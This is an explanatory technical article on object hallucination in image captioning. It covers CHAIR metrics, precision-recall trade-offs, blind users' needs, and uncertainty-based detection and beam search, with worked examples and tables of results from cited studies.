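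Each further reduction in errors removes more detail than the one before. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.35 invented objects and 0.65 real ones, or about half a real object per invented one. Raising it again to 0.85 removes 0.60 invented objects and 1.40 real ones, or more than two real objects per invented one, because most of the doubtful candidates are already gone and most of the objects left to remove are real. A method can therefore seem to lose almost no detail when tested on a model that names objects very freely, but would lose a lot on a more careful model.

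### When fewer mentions mean a lower rate

Cutting mentions does not lower CHAIRi automatically. Suppose a set of captions contains n object mentions, of which h are invented, and a method removes m mentions, of which r are invented. The rate goes from h/n to (h − r)/(n − m), and the new rate is lower when

n(h − r) < h(n − m), which simplifies to r/m > h/n.

Removing mentions lowers CHAIRi only if those mentions are wrong more often than the average mention. Raising the threshold in the example meets this condition because it always removes the least likely objects. Removing the most likely object from the seven-object caption would instead raise the expected rate from 30 to 35 percent.

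Unlike CHAIRi, CHAIRs can't rise when mentions are deleted, because deleting a mention never adds an error to a caption. If the captioner keeps three of its seven mentions at random, CHAIRs falls from 96 to 69 percent, even though CHAIRi stays at 30 percent and recall falls from 98 to 42 percent.

The condition also explains why ending captions sooner can lower CHAIRi. Rohrbach and colleagues found that invented objects tend to come late in a caption, so stopping early removes mentions that are wrong more often than average. If errors were spread evenly, stopping early would not change CHAIRi.

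### Moving along a curve and moving the curve

Plotting the hallucination rate against recall for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, and changing the threshold moves the captioner along it. No other selection rule can do better with the same probabilities. For example, among all captions that name five of the eight objects, the one that names the five likeliest is expected to include the most real objects and the fewest invented ones.

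Moving the curve itself takes better information about which objects are present. Suppose an improved image encoder gives the eight candidates these calibrated probabilities instead:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.85, 0.15, 0.07, 0.02

The total is still 4.98, so the pictures contain as many objects as before, but the captioner is now less often uncertain. With a threshold of 0.5, it again names five objects. CHAIRi falls from 15 percent to 5, and recall rises from 85 percent to 95. The first captioner could reach a similar hallucination rate only with a recall of 57 percent.

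An experiment by Mañas and colleagues shows both kinds of movement in a real system. Their decoder samples 30 possible next sentences from LLaVA-1.5 and keeps the one with the highest combined score from two other components. One is a model trained to prefer descriptions without invented objects, and the other uses an object detector to estimate recall. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance, with 1 meaning that only the hallucination score counts. On MSCOCO images the results were:

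| Decoding | CHAIRi (%) | Recall (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 15.1 | 81.3 | 90 |
| Guided, weight 0 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 109 |
| Guided, weight 0.25 | 7.7 | 81.6 | 105 |
| Guided, weight 0.5 | 5.3 | 78.6 | 98 |
| Guided, weight 1 | 4.5 | 76.0 | 96 |

Across the four guided rows, fewer invented objects always come with lower recall. Greedy decoding has almost the same recall as the guided decoder with a weight of 0.25, but invents about twice as many objects per mention. The guided decoder's scoring components examine the image again, so extra visual information is a likely reason for the improvement, though the search through 30 candidates may also contribute.

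### The best threshold for a given reader

The curve shows which combinations are possible, but choosing among them requires a view of what each outcome is worth. Let a correct mention be worth b to the reader and let a false one cost c. Naming an object with probability p is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, and leaving it out is worth nothing. The captioner should therefore name the object when

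p > c/(b + c).

If the harm of a false mention equals the benefit of a correct one, the best threshold is 0.5. If the harm is six times the benefit, it rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. The table gives the expected value of the three captions from the first example, with b set to 1.

| Cost of a false mention | Best threshold | Caption at 0.2 | Caption at 0.5 | Caption at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 4.46 | 4.08 | 2.80 |
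| 1 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 3.46 | 2.66 |
| 6 | 0.86 | −7.84 | −0.39 | 1.81 |

Each of the three captions is the best for one kind of reader. In the last row, the caption at 0.5 is slightly worse than no caption, although 85 percent of its mentions are correct.

Leaving out a real object may also do harm. If that harm is d, the threshold becomes c/(b + c + d), so more harmful omissions call for a less cautious caption. With b = 1, c = 6 and d = 5, the threshold drops from 0.86 back to 0.5. These values can also differ between objects in the same picture. Wrongly naming a medicine may do far more harm than wrongly naming a cushion, and a single setting for the whole caption can't reflect that difference.

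### Judges of film descriptions

Rohrbach and colleagues wrote that people care more about correctness than specificity, citing the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge, a contest for systems that describe short film clips in a sentence. *Movie Description* (2016) reports the results of the 2015 contest. For each of 1,200 clips, judges ranked sentences from four systems and a human reference from 1 (best) to 5, with separate rankings for correctness, grammar, relevance and helpfulness to a blind person.

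| Source of the sentences | Average length (words) | Rank for correctness | Rank for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-Video-Concept Fusion | 5.2 | 3.10 | 3.29 |
| Temporal Attention | 3.6 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| Visual-Labels | 7.5 | 3.32 | 3.26 |
| S2VT | 8.8 | 3.55 | 3.42 |
| Human reference | 8.7 | 1.88 | 1.57 |

The two systems with the shortest sentences did best on correctness, which *Movie Description* attributes to longer sentences having more chances for error. On helpfulness to a blind person, however, Visual-Labels rose from third to first among the systems. The paper suggests that the judges penalised errors less and gave more weight to how informative the sentence was.

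This is weak support for putting correctness first, because correctness rankings don't measure how much judges value correctness compared with detail. The question about helpfulness comes closer to measuring that, and the top two systems were only 0.03 of a rank apart on it. The judges didn't object to length in itself either, since the human sentences were about as long as those of S2VT and ranked far ahead of every system. In an earlier comparison on a different set of film clips, Visual-Labels wrote longer sentences than S2VT and still ranked better for correctness. Visual-Labels relies on classifiers trained to recognise actions, objects and places, so better information may have improved the trade-off between correctness and detail.

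A newer paper, *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026), separates detail from length by rewriting human captions of MSCOCO images. One version combined the details of all five human captions, and the other restated a single caption in more words. Thirty online participants compared pairs of descriptions and preferred the detailed version to a padded one of the same length, so they evidently value information more than length. But the experiment was not designed to test whether they would choose more detail or fewer errors.

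### Blind readers

Mañas and colleagues use a visually impaired person as their example of someone who wants precise output, and a developer generating captions to train other models as someone who would accept errors to get more detail. Studies of blind people do not support such a simple division.

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) had six blind or visually impaired Twitter users go through 14 posts with automatic captions, four of which were completely wrong. The researchers then asked whether they would rather have more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was more reliable. One participant accepted some risk because the captions would be right most of the time. Another preferred less information so that she could be confident about what she was sharing.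 A third said the errors had shaken his confidence, but he still wanted more information and would decide for himself whether to trust it.

That last answer depends on readers recognising doubtful captions, which the participants often failed to do. When a caption did not fit the post, they tended to invent an explanation, even though the researchers had warned them about errors. One said she would probably have shared a photograph of Hillary Clinton, believing it showed a skateboarder.

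More recent interviews suggest that the same person wants a different balance for different tasks. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant would double-check what an AI system said about medicine but did not care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. In the threshold model, c is large for medicine and close to zero for soda. *More Than Just Access* (2026) recommends a more conservative mode, selected by the user or the context, for medical, financial and navigation tasks.

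Missing detail is a frequent complaint. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who used AI tools to identify products such as food and toiletries. Respondents rated how often they met each kind of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Accurate captions that lacked critical information were rated most frequent, at 3.82. Captions with extra incorrect details scored 3.01, and completely made-up captions 2.66. One respondent wanted to know the colour of a lipstick but was told everything except that. Another learned that a can held beans, but not which kind.

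These ratings measure how often people notice an error, not how much harm it does. The most serious examples in the survey were false statements. A tool identified canned pears as peaches for someone whose husband is very allergic to peaches, and another respondent got completely wrong names for medicines. People may also notice omissions more easily, because they know what they were looking for but have no reason to doubt a plausible false detail.

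In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of difficult images. When participants had only one description of an image, they flagged 24 claims, 13 for lack of detail and another five for tentative wording. Only seven were factual errors. One participant found a description very reliable because it sounded factual, although it was among those with the most errors. Judging by these reactions, a confident, detailed and partly invented description may earn more trust than a cautious one.

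The same experiment tested a way to keep the detail and still warn the reader. Participants saw a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed, along with a single description that included the variations. They now flagged 118 claims, of which 63 were factual errors, and their average reliability rating fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7. Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred seeing variations to a single description.

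Omissions can also mislead. In *Querying Multimodal Scientific Papers with AI* (2026), AI descriptions of multi-panel figures covered only some of the panels, and a blind researcher concluded that a figure had fewer parts than it did. Participants also found dense descriptions hard to follow, so adding detail does not always help. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between detailed and concise walking directions, but more agreement about form. Participants wanted a short overview followed by specifics, with distances in metres or steps instead of general warnings about cars.

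Readers using a conversational app can ask for whatever the first description left out. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's vision-language model. The first descriptions contained no hallucination in 91.8 percent of cases. But participants asked follow-up questions in 68 percent of the 551 diary entries, and the app answered 22.2 percent of questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8 percent. One participant complained that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth". A cautious first description may therefore only postpone the risk of error until the reader asks about the missing detail.

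None of these studies varied how strongly the decoder favoured confident outputs and then measured how well blind readers managed a task. They show that how much caption errors matter depends on the person, the task and the object, but they don't provide values for b, c and d.

### Where the model breaks down

The threshold model treats each object as a separate decision, but in a real caption one invented object can lead to another. Blocking the first error may therefore prevent the second, which makes caution more effective than the model predicts. Caution can also remove more correct detail than the model predicts, because a change of wording early in the caption may lose real objects that would have come later.

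Dependence between errors also affects the two CHAIR measures differently. Suppose each caption has two object mentions, each with a 20 percent chance of being false. If the errors are independent, CHAIRs, the share of captions with at least one false mention, is 36 percent. If the two mentions are always both right or both wrong, CHAIRs is only 20 percent. CHAIRi, the share of mentions that are false, is 20 percent in both cases.

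A decoder works with probabilities for the next token, not the probability that each object is present. The word for a real object can have a low probability because several other real objects could be named first, or because "man", "person" and "cyclist" would all fit. A decoder that avoids low-probability words can therefore omit true details that are visually clear.

The probabilities may also be miscalibrated. The captioning system in the study by MacLeod and colleagues reported a 98 percent chance that a photograph of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse on a green field. Miscalibration does more harm when it changes the order of the candidates. If a model is overconfident about everything but still ranks the objects correctly, the trade-off curve stays the same and only the threshold values are wrong. A threshold of 0.85 might then let through five objects instead of three,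 which a developer could correct by testing several thresholds on labelled images.

An error in the ranking does more harm. Suppose the first example had a ninth candidate, which the model gives a probability of 0.98 although such objects are present only 10 percent of the time. At a threshold of 0.85, the captioner would then name four objects, and the expected hallucination rate would rise from 6 to 27 percent. Raising the threshold would remove the real objects at 0.90 and 0.95 before this one.

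## Does a model's confidence show which objects it has invented?

A penalty on uncertain text removes invented objects efficiently only if the model assigns lower confidence to them than to real ones. Experiments since 2021 have found that it usually does, but the difference is small. The model still assigns high confidence to many invented objects and low confidence to many real ones.

### Entropy and false words

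The standard measure of uncertainty in this work is *entropy*, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), added up over every token v in the vocabulary

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and 1.10 when three do. In the umbrella example, the entropy after "A man holding a" is 1.081, because "racket", "bat" and "phone" share the probability. After "A man holding an", it is 0.325, because "umbrella" has 0.90 and "apple" has 0.10. The man is holding only an umbrella, so in this example the higher entropy correctly marks the wording more likely to lead to an invented object.

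Xiao and Wang explain why this should often work. At each step, some words in the vocabulary suit the image and others would be false. If the decoder draws words at random, the chance of a hallucination is the total probability of the false ones. Entropy has one term for each word, so it splits into the same two groups:

H = (sum of −p log p over suitable words) + (sum of −p log p over false words)

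After "an", for example, "umbrella" contributes 0.095 and "apple" contributes 0.230. When the chance of a hallucination is close to zero, every false word has a probability close to zero, so the second sum is also close to zero.

The reverse does not follow, and Xiao and Wang acknowledge that no monotonic relationship can be derived. The term −p log p is zero both when p is 0 and when p is 1, so a model that gives a probability of 0.98 to a single false word has very low entropy and a 98 percent chance of hallucinating. The first sum can also be large when there is no risk of hallucination. If the man were holding a racket, a bat and a phone, the entropy after "a" would still be 1.081, although all three words would be true.

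### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

One model's entropy can't show whether several words fit equally well or the model simply doesn't know. To separate these cases, Xiao and Wang used an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained copies of the same captioning model. Each copy receives the same image and the same text so far, and predicts the next token. For M copies with predictions p₁ to p_M, the calculation is:

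average prediction = (p₁ + … + p_M) ÷ M

total uncertainty = H(average prediction)

aleatoric uncertainty = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) ÷ M

epistemic uncertainty = total uncertainty − aleatoric uncertainty

**Aleatoric uncertainty** is the average spread of each copy's own prediction. **Epistemic uncertainty** is the remainder, and it measures how much the copies disagree. Xiao and Wang illustrate the difference with three models that are each sure of a different token:

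| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Average prediction | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The total uncertainty is 1.10 and the aleatoric part is 0.11, which leaves 0.99 for the epistemic part. If every model had instead given each token a third of the probability, the total would again be 1.10, but all of it would be aleatoric. The method needs at least two models, because with only one, the average prediction is that model's own and the formula always gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero.

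### The 2021 tests on MSCOCO

Xiao and Wang trained four kinds of captioning model on MSCOCO: three recurrent networks that used the image in different ways (FC, Att2In and BUTD) and a Transformer. They recorded the entropy at the step where the model named each object in its captions, then grouped the objects by entropy. For all four models, the share of objects that were hallucinated rose with entropy.

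CHAIR can't check verbs, so the researchers also judged by hand whether 400 verbs from each model fitted the image. The table gives the percentage that didn't fit.

| Entropy at the verb | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 12.9 | 6.6 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
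| 3.2 to 4.0 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Above 4.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 43.8 |

For FC, the error rate rises from 0 percent in the lowest group to 31 percent in the highest. These percentages are rough, because splitting 400 verbs into six groups leaves an average of only 67 in each. Even in the highest group, every model got most verbs right, so deleting every verb in that group would remove more correct verbs than wrong ones.

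The correlations between uncertainty and object hallucination were low:

| Model | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| BUTD | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Att2In | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Epistemic uncertainty was a better indicator of hallucination than aleatoric uncertainty for every model, though only slightly for FC. Xiao and Wang call both correlations weak. Squaring them shows that epistemic uncertainty shares 7 to 13 percent of its variation with hallucination, and aleatoric uncertainty 2 to 9 percent.

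Xiao and Wang's hand-picked examples show that real and invented objects can have similar entropy. BUTD correctly named an ordinary motorcycle in a parking lot with an entropy of 0.58, and a motorcycle covered in vines with an entropy of 4.80. The second figure is close to the 5.29 for a "cake" that was really some candles in the background. High entropy can therefore mean that the picture is unusual and the word is still right. Xiao and Wang still found the link between entropy and hallucination strong enough to build their penalised beam search on it.

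### Confidence in single words

In *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023) looked only at confidence in the words that name MSCOCO objects, using captions from the pre-trained model OFA. Their *algebraic* confidence is the probability OFA assigned to the word it generated. Their *learned* confidence comes from a second, smaller network trained to predict whether a word is right.

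To train this second network, they gave OFA an image and the beginning of a human caption, then compared the next word it predicted with what people had written. If human captions of the image continued "a dog" with "sleeping", "asleep" or "laying", any of those words counted as correct and "standing" as wrong. The labels are imperfect, since "resting" would also count as wrong. The second network has an advantage over OFA because it can also use later words in the caption.

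The selection procedure starts with 25 captions from beam search, ordered by likelihood. It goes down the list and takes the first caption in which every object word has a confidence above a threshold. If none qualifies, it keeps the most likely caption. Petryk and colleagues set the threshold using separate images so that at least 99 percent of the accepted objects were real.

| Model and selection | CHAIRs (%) | CHAIRi (%) | CIDEr |
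|---|---|---|---|
| OFA Large, likeliest caption | 2.79 | 1.78 | 144.4 |
| OFA Large, algebraic confidence | 1.81 | 1.24 | 140.7 |
| OFA Large, learned confidence | 1.74 | 1.17 | 141.8 |
| OFA Large with more training data, likeliest caption | 2.20 | 1.38 | 153.3 |
| OFA Tiny, likeliest caption | 11.01 | 7.23 | 117.4 |
| OFA Tiny, algebraic confidence | 9.87 | 6.86 | 115.8 |
| OFA Tiny, learned confidence | 8.79 | 6.43 | 113.9 |

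In a separate comparison on the standard MSCOCO test images, learned confidence lowered OFA Large's CHAIRi from 2.0 to 1.4 percent, a drop of about six false mentions per thousand. Petryk and colleagues report this in their summary as a 30 percent relative reduction.

Algebraic confidence reduced hallucination more in the better model. In the table, it cut CHAIRi by 30 percent for OFA Large, but by only 5 percent for OFA Tiny, which made about four times as many errors. It also lowered caption quality somewhat in both models. In the fourth row, Petryk and colleagues instead gave the captioning model the data they had used to train the confidence network. Hallucination fell less than with learned confidence, but CIDEr rose by almost 9 points.

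Some of the improvement came from less specific wording. In the paper's examples, choosing captions by learned confidence replaced "car" with "vehicle" and "apples" with "fruit" when the picture was too unclear to confirm the more specific word. It also rejected some captions for mentioning a table that was in the picture but missing from the human labels.

Confidence worked better for comparing images than for comparing captions. In one test, the model received a caption and two images, only one of which showed the right action. The verb was more probable with the correct image 89 percent of the time, while an older image-text matching score picked the correct image 81 percent of the time. In Winoground, a harder test with pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, token confidence raised the score for choosing between images from 10.3 to 27.0 percent, but the score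 for choosing between captions fell slightly, from 30.8 to 29.3 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent on both. One likely reason for the difference is that general language patterns affect a caption's probability equally whichever image comes with it, so they cancel out when the model compares images but not when a decoder chooses between different words for one image.

### Measuring the overlap with AUROC

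Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a score detects invented objects, because most objects in a caption are real. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that a detector that called every object real would be right more than 84 percent of the time on LLaVA-1.5's captions. Researchers therefore often report **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of invented objects that a detector catches against the share of real objects it wrongly flags, at every threshold.

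The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen invented object has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen real one. Suppose two invented objects have entropies of 3.0 and 1.0, and four real ones have 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0. There are eight pairs of one invented and one real object. The first invented object has the higher entropy in all four of its pairs, and the second in two of its four, so the AUROC is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

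Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, tested three measures of confidence on more than 4,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5: entropy, the margin between the two most likely tokens, and the log probability of the chosen token. Even combined, these measures separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.73. This means that in more than a quarter of pairs of one invented and one real object, they rated the invented object as more likely to be real.

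Fieback and colleagues found much the same with four vision-language models, using MSCOCO photographs and a set of street scenes. They tested log probability and entropy separately, then a classifier that also used attention to the image and the object's position and frequency in the text.

| Model | Images | Log probability | Entropy | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | MSCOCO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
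| mPLUG-Owl | MSCOCO | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| MiniGPT-4 | MSCOCO | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MSCOCO | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| InstructBLIP | Street scenes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| mPLUG-Owl | Street scenes | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Street scenes | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Street scenes | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.87 |

On the street scenes, the confidence signals were often not far above chance. Their performance also depended on the decoder. These captions came from random sampling, and with beam search the AUROC of entropy on MSCOCO rose to 0.71 for InstructBLIP and 0.73 for mPLUG-Owl.

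Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, compared four confidence measures with attention-based detectors on LLaVA-1.5. All four did worse than the two best attention detectors, which reached only 0.75 and 0.77. *HaloProbe* lists an accuracy of 50.6 percent for a detector that uses only uncertainty. But that result comes from 200 images chosen because they provoke hallucinations, so it is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

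An AUROC of about 0.7 understates how well confidence separates real objects from invented ones, because the captioner has already left out the objects it considers least likely. In the previous section's example, a captioner with a threshold of 0.5 names five objects, with probabilities from 0.60 to 0.98. Although its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the AUROC is only 0.78 among those five objects, compared with 0.88 over all eight candidates.

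Other signals from the same models do better, so the low figures are not just an effect of this selection. Yang and colleagues reached 0.79 using only the object's category and its position in the caption, and 0.94 with a detector that reads detailed attention patterns. Zohrabi and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 usually mentioned invented objects only once and late in the text, but often repeated real ones. When they removed position and repetition from their detector, the average CHAIRs of the captions it helped to correct rose from 19.4 to 36.1 percent.

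### How a model can be confident and wrong

When the image provides little evidence, the model can choose the next word based on the words it has already written, an influence called the language prior. Yang and colleagues call the result "confident visual ungrounding".

Suppose a model is captioning an image of a kitchen that contains a goat but no refrigerator, and the caption so far is "a kitchen with a stove and a". Suppose also that the model's probability for each possible next word is proportional to how often the word follows this text in ordinary captions, multiplied by a factor for the evidence in the image.

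| Next word | Share in ordinary captions | Factor from the image | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refrigerator | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| goat | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| all other words | 0.19 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The image favours the goat over the refrigerator by 40 to 1, but the model still gives the refrigerator twice the goat's probability. A decoder that selects high-confidence words would keep the invented refrigerator and drop the real goat. A real network doesn't calculate the evidence from the image separately from how common each object is in kitchens, but it learns from captions in which kitchens have refrigerators far more often than goats.

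Yang and colleagues looked for this process inside LLaVA-1.5. For each of 180 correct mentions of objects, they covered the object in the image and compared the result with that of covering another area of the same size. The caption stayed the same. They measured *attention*, the weight that each part of the network gives to the image and to earlier text. In one of the network's 1,024 attention heads, the weight on the image fell from 0.264 to 0.206. In another, the weight on the word being written rose by 0.103 and the weight on recent text by 0.019. They conclude that language cues keep the sentence going after the visual evidence is removed. The experiment supports this explanation, but it doesn't measure how confident the model remains in the word.

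An ensemble may not catch such errors either. If every copy has learned from the same captions that kitchens have refrigerators, they will agree on the refrigerator and epistemic uncertainty will be low. Xiao and Wang accept that a very confident model can still hallucinate. The newer detection studies don't show how well ensembles would work with vision-language models. The confidence scores that Fieback, Song, Yang and their colleagues tested each come from a single model, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty, which was the better indicator in 2021.

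### Calibrating the scores

Recalibrating the scores without changing their order does not change the AUROC, but a detector with better information can also be well calibrated. On MSCOCO, the hallucination risk predicted by Fieback and colleagues' combined classifier differed from the actual rate by an average of 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points.

Other detectors have been less reliable. *SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) describes a system that marks the false passages in a description and gives a confidence for each. A vision-language model fine-tuned for this task was good at finding the passages but overconfident, while a simpler word-labelling model was better calibrated but missed more of them. Combining the two gave a calibration correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect.

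### Correcting captions on confidence alone

Yang and colleagues also tested a decoder that acts on these weak signals. Their corrector checks each object as the model names it. If the risk score is too high, the corrector goes back to the start of the mention, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue from there. They normally use the attention-based detector, but in one comparison they used only the three confidence signals. They set the threshold to keep 90 percent of real mentions.

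When the corrector used confidence alone, CHAIR on AMBER, the share of object mentions that are false, rose from 7.8 to 8.5 percent, even though the corrector's main task was to lower it. The share of answers with at least one invented object fell slightly, from 36.4 to 35.8 percent, and coverage rose from 51.0 to 51.3 percent.

A rough calculation shows how replacing flagged objects can add more invented objects than it removes. At a CHAIR of 7.8 percent, 1,000 mentions include 922 real objects and 78 invented ones. A threshold that keeps 90 percent of the real objects flags 92 of them. At that threshold, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 might flag 30 percent of the invented objects, or 23. If all 115 flagged objects were replaced, four in five replacements would remove a real object. If more than 23 of the replacements were themselves invented, the captions would contain more invented objects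 than before.

Fieback and colleagues found a similar problem in LURE, an earlier correction method that flags objects using log probability and position. On captions from InstructBLIP, LURE flagged 77 percent of the invented objects but also 42 percent of the real ones, and fewer than one in five flagged objects were invented. After a second model rewrote the captions, CHAIRi rose from 10.4 to 10.9 percent. When they replaced LURE's rule with their combined classifier, CHAIRi fell to 9.8 percent.

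The same rule worked much better on mPLUG-Owl, where CHAIRi fell from 30.2 to 14.2 percent, even though LURE flagged 46 percent of the real objects. mPLUG-Owl invented so many objects that rewriting its captions with a more accurate model helped even when the rule flagged the wrong words, so a poor detector can appear successful if the original captions are bad enough.

Entropy may be more useful as a supplement to another signal. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts LLaVA-1.5's internal state whenever a separate risk score passes a threshold, and lowers that threshold at steps that follow high entropy. Compared with a fixed threshold that triggered almost equally often, the varying threshold reduced CHAIRs from 30.5 to 29.0 percent and CHAIRi from 14.0 to 13.6 percent.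 Alvi and colleagues call the gain modest and give no confidence intervals. They measured caption length but not recall, so some of the gain could come from naming fewer real objects.

Their measurements also show why high entropy alone is a poor sign that the model has invented an object. They measured the model's entropy when it committed to short answers and set a threshold that only a tenth of those answers exceeded. When the model wrote captions, 72 percent of its steps were above that threshold.

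## What happens when beam search penalises uncertainty?

Uncertainty is only a weak sign of hallucination, but a decoder can still use it to choose between captions. Xiao and Wang's uncertainty-aware beam search lowers the score of each partial caption according to how uncertain the model was while generating it. In their experiments with captioning models, this reduced both the hallucination rate and caption quality, as measured by CIDEr. The loss of quality depended heavily on which kind of uncertainty the decoder penalised.

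*Extended Answer and Uncertainty Aware Neural Question Generation* (2019) used an earlier form of the technique to generate questions about a paragraph of text. It ranked candidate questions by combining their log-likelihood with an entropy-based score. Xiao and Wang later applied the idea to reducing hallucination, and separated aleatoric uncertainty (the spread of each model's own prediction) from epistemic uncertainty (the disagreement between models).

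### One step of the search

The decoder ranks partial captions by this score:

score = log probability − λ × accumulated uncertainty

A larger penalty weight λ favours captions with less uncertainty. With an ensemble of models, each step works as follows:

1. The decoder starts with the partial captions it kept from the step before. Their number is the beam size.
2. Every model in the ensemble predicts the next token for each partial caption. The decoder averages the predictions and calculates the uncertainty.
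3. It extends each partial caption with every possible token, adds the token's log probability to the score, and subtracts λ times the uncertainty at that step.
4. It keeps the extensions with the highest scores and drops the rest.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a vase of yellow tulips on a shelf. The ensemble has two models, the beam size is two, and neither partial caption has accumulated any uncertainty yet.

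| Partial caption | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a vase of flowers on a (probability 0.10) | table 0.90, shelf 0.10 | table 0.30, shelf 0.70 | table 0.60, shelf 0.40 | 0.468 | 0.205 |
| a vase full of bright yellow (probability 0.06) | flowers 0.85, roses 0.15 | flowers 0.75, roses 0.25 | flowers 0.80, roses 0.20 | 0.493 | 0.008 |

The models disagree about what the vase is standing on but largely agree about the word after "bright yellow". The four possible extensions get these scores:

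| Extension | No penalty | Epistemic, λ = 10 | Aleatoric, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| … on a table | −2.81 | −4.86 | −4.69 |
| … on a shelf | −3.22 | −5.27 | −5.09 |
| … bright yellow flowers | −3.04 | −3.12 | −5.01 |
| … bright yellow roses | −4.42 | −4.50 | −6.39 |

Ordinary beam search keeps "table" and "flowers", and ranks the nonexistent table first. The epistemic penalty ranks "flowers" first once λ passes about 1.1. At a λ of 10, it keeps "flowers" and "roses" and permanently discards "table". The aleatoric penalty leaves the original choice unchanged, because each model's prediction is about equally spread out in both cases.

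The epistemic penalty also removes the real shelf and keeps the hallucinated roses. It measures uncertainty before the decoder picks the next word, so every continuation of the same partial caption, whether "table" or "shelf", loses the same amount. The penalty can therefore only favour one partial caption over another. With a beam of one, there is only one partial caption, so the decoder writes the same caption as greedy decoding whatever the value of λ.

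Penalising each chosen word for being improbable would not solve this. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines an object's uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability of the object's word, and finds that most invented objects are in the high-uncertainty range. But beam search already adds up log p for every word, so subtracting λ × (−log p) for every word would multiply each caption's score by 1 + λ and leave the ranking unchanged.

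### The experiment on four captioning models

Xiao and Wang tested the penalty on the four kinds of model they had used to study uncertainty: FC, Att2In, BUTD and a Transformer. For each kind, they used an ensemble of five trained models to generate captions for the standard MSCOCO test images.

They tried values of λ from 10 to 80 for epistemic uncertainty, and from 0.1 to 4 for aleatoric and total uncertainty. The ranges differ because epistemic uncertainty is much smaller. A λ of 4 on aleatoric or total uncertainty can therefore be a stronger penalty than a λ of 40 on epistemic uncertainty, so a fair comparison has to be based on the resulting captions.

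Xiao and Wang plotted CIDEr against CHAIRi for each of the four models, and both scores fell as λ rose in every case. The epistemic penalty gave the best trade-off curve, with higher CIDEr than the other two penalties. The total and aleatoric penalties are similar because most of the total uncertainty is usually aleatoric.

A lower CIDEr doesn't show what the captions lost, since CIDEr also falls when a caption says the same thing in unusual words. So for BUTD, Xiao and Wang also counted the words and objects in the captions and measured the share of captions that were generic enough to fit almost any image.

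| Penalty | λ | Average length (words) | Object mentions | Hallucinated (%) | Generic captions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.31 | 7,328 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Epistemic | 10 | 9.21 | 7,195 | 5.2 | 0 |
| Epistemic | 20 | 9.16 | 7,078 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Epistemic | 40 | 9.15 | 6,912 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Epistemic | 80 | 9.12 | 6,493 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
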